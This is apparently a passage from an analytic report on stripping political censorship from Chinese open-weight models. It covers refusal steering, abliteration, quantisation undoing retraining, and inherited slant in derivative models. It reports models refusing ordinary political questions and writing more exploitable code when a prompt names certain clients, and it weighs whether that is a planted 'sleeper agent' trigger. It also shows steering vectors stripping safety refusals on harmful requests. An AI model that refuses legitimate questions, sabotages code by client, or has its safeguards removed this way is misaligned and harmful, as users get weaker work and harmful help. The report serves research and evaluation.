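The weights *w*ₖ add up to 1 and are larger for answers the model was more likely to give. With equal weights, four refusals and one proper answer would have a score of (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. Any score above zero counts as a refusal.

The researchers report using greedy decoding, in which a model always chooses its most probable token, so the five answers should be nearly identical and may have added little. If so, much of the variation in the scores would have come from the judge.

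The researchers calculated the steering vector by giving more influence to prompts with clearer scores. They reduced the influence of directions in which the activations for ordinary answers already varied a lot, since a push in those directions would be more likely to disturb normal behaviour. The most successful version used small pushes in 16 layers. For comparison, they also tried the plain difference between averages.

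They then tested the steered models on 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics and on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse:

| Model | Vector | Political refusals | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Best version | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Difference between averages | 92% → 33% | 99% → 81% |
| 4 billion weights, with reasoning | Best version | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
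| 4 billion weights, without reasoning | Best version | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

Refusals by the 80-billion-weight model fell from 314 of the 340 political prompts to 81, or 24 percent. The researchers regard this as complete removal because they had set 30 to 40 percent as a reasonable refusal rate, given that some of the prompts ask for help with things like incitement to insurrection. By that standard, the steered model may have answered a few prompts it should have refused. The researchers don't report how many of the 81 refusals were reasonable and how many were remaining censorship.

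The 99 percent safety score is the most important result because it suggests that a host can separate the two kinds of refusal. But it was the best of eight combinations of method and training prompts tried on this model, and the other seven scored between 81 and 92 percent. Picking the best of several results tends to exaggerate how well a method works. A better test would use a second set of harmful requests only after the vector had been chosen.

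Both small models became much more willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers suggest that small models represent all refusals in similar ways, so a vector is less able to target one kind. This is plausible, but Frank found nearly perpendicular directions for political and safety refusals in other small models, including one from Alibaba. The vector may also have suited the large model better because the researchers used that model to choose their method.

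Steering also made Qwen3-Next-80B worse at some tasks. Its score on difficult engineering questions fell from 76.9 to 67.7 percent, and it solved three fewer of 164 programming problems. Its scores on school mathematics and following instructions barely changed. The drop in engineering would matter to many hosts, particularly those that never use the model for political questions.

### One direction, many numbers

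The vector matched refusals most closely in layer 42, one of the deeper layers, where the correlation between the activations' position along the vector and the refusal scores peaked at 0.835. The ten largest components of that layer's vector accounted for only 1.9 percent of its total magnitude.

They take this spread as evidence against the view that refusal depends on a single direction. It isn't good evidence, because a single direction can involve any number of activations, just as *r* = (0.6, 0.8) involves both in the worked example. The result does show that a host couldn't remove the restriction by switching off ten activations. To find out whether political refusal involves several directions, researchers would have to remove one and see whether the others still cause refusals.

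### Adding restrictions by the same method

Steering can add restrictions as well as remove them. The researchers reversed the vector for Qwen3-Next-80B and asked the model about politics around the world, including whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. The refusal rate rose from 25 to nearly 50 percent, with little effect on ordinary prompts. Stronger steering raised it to 72 percent but also caused some additional refusals on other prompts. When they tried to make the model refuse every political question, it refused most other questions too.

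Whoever runs the model can use this method to add restrictions as well as remove them. A company could keep a customer service assistant out of political arguments, for example, or a government could impose its own restrictions on a foreign model.

### Edited models for download

Multiverse Computing also offers a modified Qwen3-Next-80B for download, *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored*. According to its model card, the model gives balanced answers on sensitive Chinese subjects, still refuses harmful requests and has "effectively unchanged" benchmark results. The benchmark claim is hard to reconcile with the loss in engineering, unless the download uses a different edit from the one in the paper.

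In July 2026 Multiverse Computing released modified versions of Zhipu AI's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (Multiverse Computing, 2026) describes the method as removing "the specific weights responsible" for the political restrictions. This is probably not literally true, because if Lin is right that post-training adds no separate filter, few weights are likely to serve only censorship. Multiverse also put both models through what it calls an "extensive healing process", which suggests that the removal did some damage. If the healing involved more training, as the word usually implies, these models combine editing with retraining.

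After healing, the benchmark scores of Multiverse's models were mixed but mostly close to the originals. GLM 5.1 fell from 42 to 38 percent on a test of command-line tasks and rose from 25.6 to 30.2 percent on a programming test. Qwen 3.6 lost about 3.5 points on a test of following instructions and gained about one on a test of using tools. Removing censorship is unlikely to have caused a gain of nearly five points, so these figures may include a good deal of random variation.

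To measure censorship, Multiverse used an internal benchmark of political, sensitive and harmful prompts. It reports that after editing, the models' response rates were comparable to those of American and French models. Outsiders can't check this without the prompts, and the response rates may include answers that repeat the Chinese government's position.

The company had previously released DeepSeek R1 Slim, a compressed R1 with its political restrictions removed. The July announcement mentions that release but gives no measurements for it. Compression would make any measurements harder to interpret, because a model that loses many of its weights could also lose some trained behaviors by accident. A fair test would compare three models: the original R1, R1 compressed in the same way without the political edit, and R1 Slim. The difference between the last two would isolate the effect of the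 edit.

### Interpretic AI's edit

The largest reported reduction came from Interpretic AI, which published an edited Qwen3.8-27B on Hugging Face on 31 October 2026. Interpretic put Pan and Xu's political questions to the original and edited models in Chinese and used an unnamed language model to judge the answers. On the 113 sensitive questions, the judge model classified 98 of the original model's answers as censored, compared with 4 of the edited model's.

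The change is far too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the English version of anoni.net's digest, reports that Interpretic's model page describes the method as a "targeted weight edit" and provides no paper or code. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication.

If the original model rarely refuses, most of the 98 answers must have evaded the question or repeated the official line, so an edit that only stopped refusals couldn't have reduced the count to 4. Either Interpretic's edit also changed the official-line answers, or the judge scored the edited model too leniently.

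The judge could also have correctly marked answers as uncensored even though they were wrong. When Frank's edit led Qwen3-8B to write about Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square, the answer was useless, but a judge looking for censorship might have marked it uncensored. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct. Because the edited weights are public, other researchers could repeat the questions with a judge they name and check the answers against known facts, as Nous did for Arete.

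### Compared with further training

Editing usually takes far fewer resources than further training. Microsoft used about 460,000 examples to retrain R1, while the vector for Qwen3-Next-80B required judged answers to roughly 5,200 prompts and no training. Once someone publishes an abliterated model, other hosts only have to download it. The savings are smaller for the biggest models, because finding a direction still requires enough hardware to run them.

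Further training gives a developer more control over side effects, since the examples can include behaviour that the model should keep, as Microsoft's did. Someone editing a model can protect other behaviour less directly, by choosing the prompts used to calculate the direction. With only prompts about China, the method that later scored 99 percent on JailbreakBench scored 90 percent and removed fewer political refusals. Adding mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation to the prompts improved both results.

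A more basic limitation of standard abliteration is that it targets refusals. An answer that Taiwan has always belonged to China isn't a refusal, so there may be no refusal signal to remove. Ko's abliterated Qwen model stopped refusing questions about 1989 but still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Alibaba's newer models seem to give official-line answers more often than they refuse, so abliteration may become less useful against political censorship even if it still removes refusals.

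*Refusal Steering* might do better, because it calculated its vector using a judge that counted official-line answers as refusals. But it reports only one combined rate, which fell from 92 to 24 percent, so readers can't tell how much of the official line disappeared. Separate counts for refusals, official-line answers and omissions would show this.

Retraining can target official-line answers directly by giving the model a better answer to imitate, as Nous did in English. Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs AI models, gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder extra training to remove political censorship, bias and propaganda. On Hirundo's own 500 questions, a judge found 46.6 percent of answers censored, biased or propagandistic before the training and 4 percent after. That is close to Interpretic's 3.5 percent, but the models, questions and judges were different, so the results don't show whether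 training or editing works better.

Retraining doesn't always succeed either, as R1 1776's answers in Chinese suggest. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them.

Unlike retraining, an edit can't supply missing facts, but *Refusal Steering* found that Qwen already had substantial knowledge of the subjects it refused to discuss.

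## Political context and the security of generated code

Many companies use Chinese models to write software and never ask them about politics. The political restrictions would still matter to these users if they made the code worse when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive client. Three companies have tested for this effect, and all three report finding it.

### R1 and Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports a test of R1 on 50 programming tasks. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so no filter on a hosted service could interfere. The basic system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and most of the 121 versions also named a client, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. R1 attempted every task five times with each version,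 for a total of 30,250 requests.

In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt named no client or place, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt specified an industrial control system based in Tibet. The word "Tibet" may not account for the whole difference, because the second prompt also introduced an industrial control system. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of system with no location, but CrowdStrike gives no figure for that.

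Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the two percentages represent about 48 and 68 vulnerable programs. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 3 percent of the time. But this gap seems to be the largest of about 120 comparisons, which makes it less convincing than the same result from a single comparison planned in advance. CrowdStrike's more persuasive finding is that code was significantly less secure with mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

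A language model judged the code, and a person who checked 85 of its verdicts found 91 percent of them correct. Random mistakes would tend to hide a gap, and mistakes could create a false one only if the model judged code that mentioned Tibet more strictly.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time. In some of these cases, its reasoning trace contained a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, but its reply was only a one-sentence apology. This differs from R1's censored answers to political questions, which usually came with an empty trace.

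In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for Uyghurs, using a prompt with several sensitive terms. The website had a sign-up form and an admin panel but didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. R1's websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less serious.

### Code for an American agency

In *What's in America's Code?* (2026), Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, tested four newer Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said the code was for a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130 percent higher than when the prompt named no client. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20 and 5 percent, Kimi's stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

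Booz Allen concludes that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government. This conclusion treats the 5 percent rise as a real effect, although the company gives no significance tests or margins of error. The technical appendix to its report, *What's in America's Code?*, lists 3,389 runs, but the company scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 client descriptions, each combination would have seven or eight runs, covering several tasks. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the most important comparisons probably had more runs.

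The refusals could also distort the scores, because if a model refuses the harder tasks for one client but attempts them for another, the remaining programs aren't comparable. The client in the main comparison is also both American and a government agency, so any difference in scores could come from either. Booz Allen tested a prompt about a Chinese central government agency, which could help separate the two, but the published scores don't include it.

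In another test, the models received 20 requests for US government tools concerning China or Russia. One request was for software to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and its counterpart concerned Russia's Cozy Bear. Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". This can't be literally true, because the highest refusal rate in its chart is 80 percent and two of the China requests had no Russian counterpart. The weaker claim that the models refused more often when the subject was China would fit what Liu and colleagues found by changing only the country in a request.

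Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of intentional flaws and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure. A ban may be defensible as a precaution, but the 130 percent figure is weak support for it without a measure of uncertainty.

### One app for different clients

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a narrower and better-controlled experiment by Hirundo, the company that retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove political censorship. Hirundo had the original 30-billion-parameter model repeatedly build the same web service, which had to let users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Between runs, Hirundo changed only the phrase in the system prompt that named the client.

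The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. As neutral comparisons, it built 190 with no client named and 190 for a football fan club. Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. An app counted as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded, so the result didn't depend on a language model to assess the code.

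*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* gives the rates behind Hirundo's three main claims:

| Problem | Client | Compared with | Advertised increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | US defence contractor: 70% | Chinese defence contractor: 59% | 19% |
| Exploitable despite a security instruction | US defence contractor: 74% | Neutral clients: 59% | 27% |
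| Any user can read everyone's secrets | Hong Kong democracy group: nearly half | Neutral clients: about a third | 28% |

The gap between the two defence contractors is 70 − 59 = 11 percentage points. To get the advertised figure, Hirundo divided the gap by the lower rate:

(70 − 59) / 59 ≈ 0.19

The "19% more likely" figure is a relative increase. About 133 of 190 apps were exploitable for the American client, compared with 112 for the Chinese one. The relative and absolute figures are both correct, but the same absolute gap produces a larger relative increase when the starting rate is lower. CrowdStrike's gap was only 8.2 percentage points, but this was a 43 percent increase because R1 started from 19 percent.

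According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Hirundo's tests found that each of the three gaps was unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the gaps is much less certain. For the two defence contractors, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 21 points.

That comparison is the cleanest of the three because the clients differ only in nationality. On its own, though, it can't show whether the American client got worse code or the Chinese client got better code than usual. The comparison with neutral clients could help, but it involves clients that differ in more than politics, such as a defence contractor and a football club.

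Hirundo chose this task because it had the clearest gap in a small sample of 11 tasks. If the client's name had no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one would still look significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43 percent. Building new apps for the main experiment would guard against such a fluke, but the 11-point gap would still be an estimate for the task on which the effect seemed strongest, not for programming in general.

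Most of the apps this model wrote would also have failed the full functional check that BaxBench requires before scoring an app on its leaderboard. Hirundo therefore tested every app that ran. A developer would have had to repair many of these apps before using them, and might have noticed some of the security flaws while doing so.

Code models can also be sensitive to wording that has nothing to do with politics. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that small changes to a prompt can lead to vulnerable code, based on tests of models including Qwen3-Coder and Meta's CodeLlama. Building 190 apps from one phrase averages out the randomness in the model's output, but not the effects of that phrase's particular wording. Hirundo would have stronger evidence if it had described each client in 20 different ways and found that most of the American descriptions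 produced worse code than the Chinese ones. CrowdStrike's experiment is better in this respect because it covered many more tasks and descriptions.

### What the retraining shows

Hirundo repeated the experiment on a model it had retrained using what it calls behavioural unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model forget one behaviour while keeping its other abilities. The retraining had cut censored or slanted answers from 46.6 to 4 percent on CCPC-500, Hirundo's set of 500 political questions. The three code gaps were no longer significant in the retrained model.

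(Hirundo had earlier retrained a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and reported a fall from 89.8 to 2.8 percent on the same questions.)

The retraining is evidence that the political behaviour and the code gaps are connected, since training aimed at one seems to have changed the other. Luria also presents it as the first proof that the vulnerability is in the weights, but there was already little doubt about that. CrowdStrike had run R1's weights directly, and Hirundo ran the model itself with the same settings throughout, so the model's response to each client's name had to come from its weights.

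The evidence for that connection isn't strong yet. A gap that is no longer statistically significant may still exist. With 190 apps per client, a remaining gap of eight or nine points between the defence contractors would usually be too small to reach significance. It would be better to test whether the gap shrank by more than chance would explain. Even if it had fallen from 11 points to exactly zero, a reduction that large would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time, assuming the retrained model's overall rates were similar. The three gaps together may provide stronger evidence, since each comparison used different apps.

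Further training can also change behaviour it wasn't aimed at. Hirundo could check this by giving another copy of the model the same amount of training on something unrelated, such as cooking questions. If the code gaps disappeared from that copy too, removing the political behaviour probably didn't close them.

In a comparison in the appendix, one significant gap remained: the retrained model wrote weaker code for the US defence contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo thinks the model now responds to the type of organisation instead of the country. That is possible, and it would mean that part of the original gap between those clients had nothing to do with Chinese politics. Another possible explanation is that the training removed only some of the political effect.

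Hirundo sells this kind of retraining, and its announcement links the code gaps to House committees' investigations of American firms that use Chinese models. In its digest, anoni.net said it had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team as of 1 November 2026. The retrained weights are public, so other researchers could run both models on more tasks.

### Side effect or planted trigger

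Luria compares the behaviour to a "sleeper agent", a model that acts normally until it encounters a trigger. The term suggests that someone planted the behaviour, but Hirundo says in the appendix to its own study that it can't tell whether anyone did. Finding a behaviour in the weights doesn't show why it is there, because training changes the weights whether the behaviour is intended or accidental.

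The size of the effect is one reason to doubt a deliberate trigger. Someone who wanted to sabotage American contractors would presumably want more than an extra 11 exploitable apps in every hundred, especially when 59 percent of the Chinese contractor's apps were also exploitable. The flaws were also open to off-the-shelf attacks, so any criminal or rival government could use them. A small effect would be harder to detect and easier to deny, but by that reasoning almost any small difference could count as evidence of sabotage.

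CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way in one area causes bad behaviour in others. If post-training taught R1 to associate Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with something bad, it might also write worse code for them. Lawfare says concern about this is justified and points to China's rules on AI content. Those rules make political training likely, but they aren't evidence that such training makes a model's code worse.

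Other research gives the accidental explanation better support. When Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model on censored answers about Taiwan, it also began to skip its reasoning on science questions. CrowdStrike found that reasoning models generally wrote safer code, so R1's code could become less secure if sensitive words similarly led it to reason less. Comparing the length of R1's reasoning traces with and without those words would test this. Reduced reasoning can't explain Hirundo's result, however, because that version of Qwen3-Coder doesn't write a reasoning trace.

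Political restrictions can also affect uses that didn't exist when the original model was trained, such as the small "decision models" some companies use to determine whether an AI system should act on a request. Leybovich (2026) reports in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* that Perplexity's Qwen-based decision model scored requests about China 16 points higher for restriction, on a 100-point scale, than similar requests about other places. An OpenAI decision model showed almost no difference. By Hirundo's own measurements, its patches reduced the bias by 46 to 82 percent in 17 such models.

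Perplexity had no reason to want this bias, and Alibaba is unlikely to have planned it for another company's product, so it is a plausible example of a restriction spreading by accident. However, a request about China is much more closely related to the original restriction than the security of a login page is.

If the code gaps are real, an accidental side effect is for now a better explanation than a planted trigger. Stronger evidence of a trigger would be a specific phrase that reliably produced the same useful flaw, or training examples that paired certain clients with insecure code. None of CrowdStrike, Booz Allen or Hirundo reports finding either.

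For a company deciding whether to use the code, the cause of the flaws matters less than the overall failure rate. Running the model on the company's own servers doesn't protect it, because the flaws are in the programs the model writes. Retraining doesn't replace security testing either, since Hirundo's retrained model wrote exploitable apps about as often as the original on ten other programming tasks.

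## What survives removal and what derivative models inherit

Perplexity, Nous and Hirundo each retrained a Chinese model and reported low censorship afterward, but a low score on one test can hide several problems. The model may refuse again when someone runs it differently, or it may answer but still repeat the official line. It will still lack facts it never learned, and it may still censor subjects that nobody tested.

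### Refusals that came back

Perplexity also retrained DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight distilled model, and Rager and colleagues compared two copies of the retrained model. One stored each weight in 16 bits and the other in 8, which halves the memory the model needs. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the 16-bit copy reasoned about the question and described the protests. The 8-bit copy gave R1's standard refusal without reasoning first.

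To see how far the refusals extended, the researchers used a program that searches for forbidden topics. The program uses thought token forcing, as the China Media Project did with Qwen3, to get a list of topics from the model. It then has the model write and answer six requests about each topic. If at least half of the requests fail, the program counts the topic as refused and uses it as a starting point for more lists.

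The 8-bit copy of Perplexity's model refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic, while the 16-bit copy refused none of them. DeepSeek's original refused the same ten groups and one more, protests. Storing the weights with fewer bits seems to have undone much of Perplexity's work, although a count of topics doesn't show how often the model refused.

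A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been running a quantised 8-bit version of the model, which censored much more than the version its developers had tested. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. The mistake might help explain why the China Media Project got Chinese answers that followed the official line on Perplexity's platform soon after R1 1776 came out. It can't easily explain why the English answers had improved, since the 8-bit version refused in both languages.

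*QUAIL* (2026) describes how rounding can undo training. Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. If the weights range from *w*_min to *w*_max and each gets *N* bits, the spacing is

Δ = (*w*_max − *w*_min) / 2^*N*

Suppose the weights range from −1 to 1, and retraining moves one of them from 0.30 to 0.31. With 4 bits, the values a weight can take are 2/16 = 0.125 apart, so both numbers round to 0.25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the spacing is about 0.008, so the two numbers stay different. If most changes disappear, the compressed copy of the retrained model is almost the same as a compressed copy of the original.

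Researchers have measured this effect in models trained to forget chosen material. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), models kept about 13 percent of the knowledge they were meant to lose before 4-bit quantisation and about 54 percent after it. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that 8-bit copies generally behaved much more like the uncompressed models than 4-bit copies did.

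By that standard, Perplexity's model did surprisingly badly at 8 bits. One possible reason is that R1's censorship depends heavily on the start of a reply, when the model either begins to reason or closes the trace. If Perplexity's training only narrowly changed that choice, small rounding errors could reverse it. Starting the reasoning for the 8-bit copy and checking whether it still refused would help test this guess.

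Quantised copies are also what most people with ordinary computers can run. Anyone using a quantised Arete-27B at home would need to test that file to know whether Nous's 0.9 percent figure still applies.

### The official line without the refusals

In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko compared 2-bit copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt with 2-bit copies of their abliterated versions. The original Qwen refused in 26 of 243 answers to open questions, including 23 of its 27 answers about 1989, and the abliterated Qwen never refused. That edit evidently survived heavy compression, perhaps because the edited file stored many of the changed weights at higher precision. Bolt had refused only once even before abliteration.

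Ko also asked the models to say yes or no to pairs of opposing statements. In each pair, one statement agreed with the position of Taiwan's government, or with the documented record of 1989, and the other with Beijing's position. The score for a pair is

*d* = P(yes to the first statement) − P(yes to the second)

A model scores +1 if it always takes Taiwan's side and −1 if it always takes Beijing's. The subtraction matters because abliteration can make a model more agreeable in general. The edited Bolt became more likely to say both that Taiwan is a country and that it is part of the People's Republic.

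These are the average scores for 16 pairs about sovereignty:

| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |

Abliteration changed Qwen's answers about the 1989 crackdown as well as stopping its refusals. In Traditional Chinese, the original model was about equally likely to agree that the army fired on civilians (57 percent) and that it didn't (58 percent). The edited model scored +0.63 on that pair. Some of Qwen's adherence to the official line therefore seems to depend on the same direction as its refusals.

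Much of the government's framing remained, though. The edited Qwen still had a 77 percent probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic in Traditional Chinese, 98 percent in Simplified Chinese and 80 percent in English. It called Taiwan an "inalienable" or "integral" part of China in 115 of 243 open answers, down from 166. It also sometimes used the government's term "political turmoil" for the 1989 protests without attributing it.

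The choice of Chinese script made a larger difference than abliteration in Bolt, and about as large a one in Qwen. When Ko converted the Traditional statements to Simplified characters without changing the words, every model moved towards Beijing's position. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea got almost the same scores in both scripts, so the models weren't simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese.

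Bolt had the larger gap between scripts even though an American company made it and it almost never refused. This suggests the gap comes more from the text models learn from than from refusal training. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web pages, 14.5 percent of the Simplified pages that mentioned Taiwan used terms typical of Beijing's position, compared with 3.9 percent of the Traditional ones. The sample wasn't either model's training data, so this supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

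A host can change these answers with a short system prompt. Four sentences stating that Taiwan is a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction raised the edited Qwen's sovereignty scores to at least +0.93 in all three versions. But the prompt supplied the answers, so the result shows that the model follows instructions and isn't evidence that its default position has changed. Every host would have to add the prompt, and a prompt stating the opposite would presumably work too.

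Ko acknowledges that the statements reflect a position. Calling the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" in them instead of "Taiwan" raised every model's average score, so the sovereignty results measure agreement with one way of describing the dispute. The gap between scripts remained under both names.

### Missing facts and untested subjects

A host can connect a model to a search engine to supply facts the model never learned. *Guided Intelligence* describes a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking on Hugging Face and on Kimi's own website. On Hugging Face, without internet access, the model gave propaganda-style answers about Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. On Kimi's website, where it could search, some answers were balanced and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because Moonshot gives the website's version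 additional training, and a filter cut off some of that version's other answers.

Search didn't remove every problem. When the testers asked for programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture, the website's version recommended a "South Xinjiang Study Tour" first in all six attempts. One of the universities behind the tour has worked with Xinjiang government bodies on international publicity. The model's answers about Tibet and Taiwan listed several international programmes. A benchmark about massacres and dissidents probably wouldn't include requests for travel or study recommendations, and a judge looking for refusals or slogans could easily pass the Uyghur answer.

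Rager and colleagues' search program can find subjects that people didn't think to test. They checked it on Tulu 3, whose makers had published the topics it should refuse, and it found 31 of the 36 topics. Asking Tulu 3 for a list worked almost as well, but asking DeepSeek's distilled model revealed none of the topics sensitive to the Communist Party. The program finds only refusals, so it would probably miss most of the censorship in a recent Qwen model that answers with the official line.

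### Models built on Chinese models

Many people unknowingly use Chinese models through derivatives, which other developers make by training a released model further. *Guided Intelligence*, which the China Media Project wrote with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, covers models from ten companies, including Chinese developers and foreign companies that built on their work. None of the models was completely free of official guidance.

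One of the companies, Abeja, is a Japanese firm that has received government grants to develop AI and builds on Qwen2.5. Asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, its model eventually answered in Chinese, listing the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one attempt, it said that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". When asked about the disputed Senkaku Islands, it acknowledged that Japan controlled them, but when their Chinese name, Diaoyu, was added, it claimed they had always been Chinese.

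NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot designed to follow Islamic law, showed a similar pattern. Its makers built it on DeepSeek-V3 with help from DeepSeek's team. It seemed to fall back on DeepSeek-V3's original training when questions were in Chinese or when some sensitive questions contained typing errors.

These examples don't show that developers tried to remove this guidance, although *Guided Intelligence* describes them as struggling to do so. Abeja wanted a small model that was good at Japanese, and NurAI's makers wanted religious advice. The China Media Project itself suggests that the cost of retraining discourages companies from doing it thoroughly. These cases are therefore better evidence of what survives ordinary adaptation than of what survives a determined attempt at removal.

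In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) asked each of four Japanese derivatives of Qwen 300 questions in Simplified Chinese. The questions came from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had written for testing models against the government's requirements. They counted answers containing phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model". Seventeen Chinese models used such phrases in 40.7 percent of their answers on average, compared with 5.8 percent for four of Meta's Llama models. Two of the Japanese models never used them, and the other two did so in 11 and 35.7 percent of their answers.

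Some of these refusals may have been unrelated to Chinese politics. One question was how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, which a cautious model from any country might decline to answer. One Llama model refused or hedged 21.3 percent of the time, a higher rate than three of the four derivatives.

The count could also miss answers that repeat the official line. One derivative replied to a question about Taiwan that the island is "an inseparable part of China". Another called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Neither answer, as quoted, contains a phrase the count would have caught. The researchers did read the answers from the two models that scored zero, and found that these had also lost much of the political content.

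It isn't clear why two of the models changed so much more than the others. All four had extra pre-training on Japanese text, so that alone can't be the reason. The difference might depend on which version of Alibaba's models each company started from. Ito and Takaguchi identified 19 Japanese derivatives, some built on Alibaba's base models and others on its chat versions. A company that starts from a base model avoids whatever political training Alibaba added later. The only Abeja model on the list came from a chat version, which fits this explanation, but Ito and Takaguchi don't name the four models they tested.

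Ozerov found similarly mixed results in newer models. Some fine-tuned versions of Qwen leaned less towards China and endorsed its official positions less often, but the original lean could "still creep out".

### Why Nous's result looks better

In Arete-27B, a small amount of training removed nearly all the official-line answers on Nous's test, which suggests that Qwen's political training is shallow. Results from the derivative models suggest that it goes deeper, but differences in method could explain much of the disagreement.

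The most important difference is probably that Nous set out to replace Qwen's political behaviour, while the Japanese companies were mainly trying to add Japanese-language ability. Running Nous's public test on the Japanese companies' models would show how much difference the targeted examples made.

The tests also used different languages. Nous tested only in English, whereas Abeja's model gave its most revealing answers in Japanese and Chinese, and Ko found that answers in Simplified Chinese followed the official line most strongly.

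The China Media Project and Nous also used different standards. The China Media Project counted favourable selection and emphasis, which Nous's judge could miss. The China Media Project asked each question only three times and reported the results qualitatively, so it can show that guidance survives but not how often. Nous had a much larger sample, with five answers to each prompt.

Both findings may therefore be right. Nous Research says it hasn't fixed every behaviour associated with Qwen's viewpoint, only "a potential root cause".

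### The suspicion about Nemotron

Nous suspects that Nvidia's Nemotron picked up a slant by training on Chinese models' answers, without starting from Chinese weights.

Nvidia has used Chinese models in this way. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes training on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and Nvidia's *nemotron 3 nano 30b a3b*, a page about a later model, includes the line "Improved using Qwen." According to Ko, Nvidia's documentation for Bolt lists training data generated with Qwen, Kimi and GLM models, and acknowledges that some answers from the models Bolt learned from promoted "nationalistic narratives". Nvidia filtered out those answers by searching for keywords and patterns, but the documentation doesn't say whether the filters covered Chinese text.

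This shows how a slant could be inherited, but not that one was. Nemotron 3 Ultra rarely gave the official line on Nous's English test. Bolt leaned towards Beijing in Simplified Chinese, but Claude and GPT-4o also gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese, so ordinary web text could be the cause.

One of Bolt's English answers is harder to explain that way. Asked whether it supported Taiwan independence, it said its position was "based on the One China principle" and attributed that principle to Beijing. But it declined to take a side the other two times it was asked. Nvidia could investigate by training a small Nemotron without the data from Chinese models and comparing the two models in both scripts.

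### How many hosts remove anything

Developers now base a large share of their work on Chinese models. *Guided Intelligence* reports that Qwen was the base for 39 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. In October and November of that year, people downloaded one small Qwen2.5 chat model more than 9.5 million times and built over 2,800 models on it. The products included a Brazilian legal research platform and a chatbot for Ugandan languages.

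Users often can't tell which model a derivative is based on, because licences generally don't require companies to name the original. Some Japanese derivatives are registered as "domestic base models" in government-backed projects.

Nobody seems to have counted how many hosts try to remove the political restrictions, and downloads and fine-tunes give only a rough idea. In August 2025 Ito and Takaguchi found 333 Qwen models on Hugging Face, with about 444 million downloads and 5,125 fine-tuned versions, or one for roughly every 87,000 downloads. The true ratio could be very different, because one person or program can download a model many times and companies can fine-tune it privately. Still, the gap suggests that most hosts use the weights largely unmodified. Most published fine-tunes probably have some purpose other than politics.

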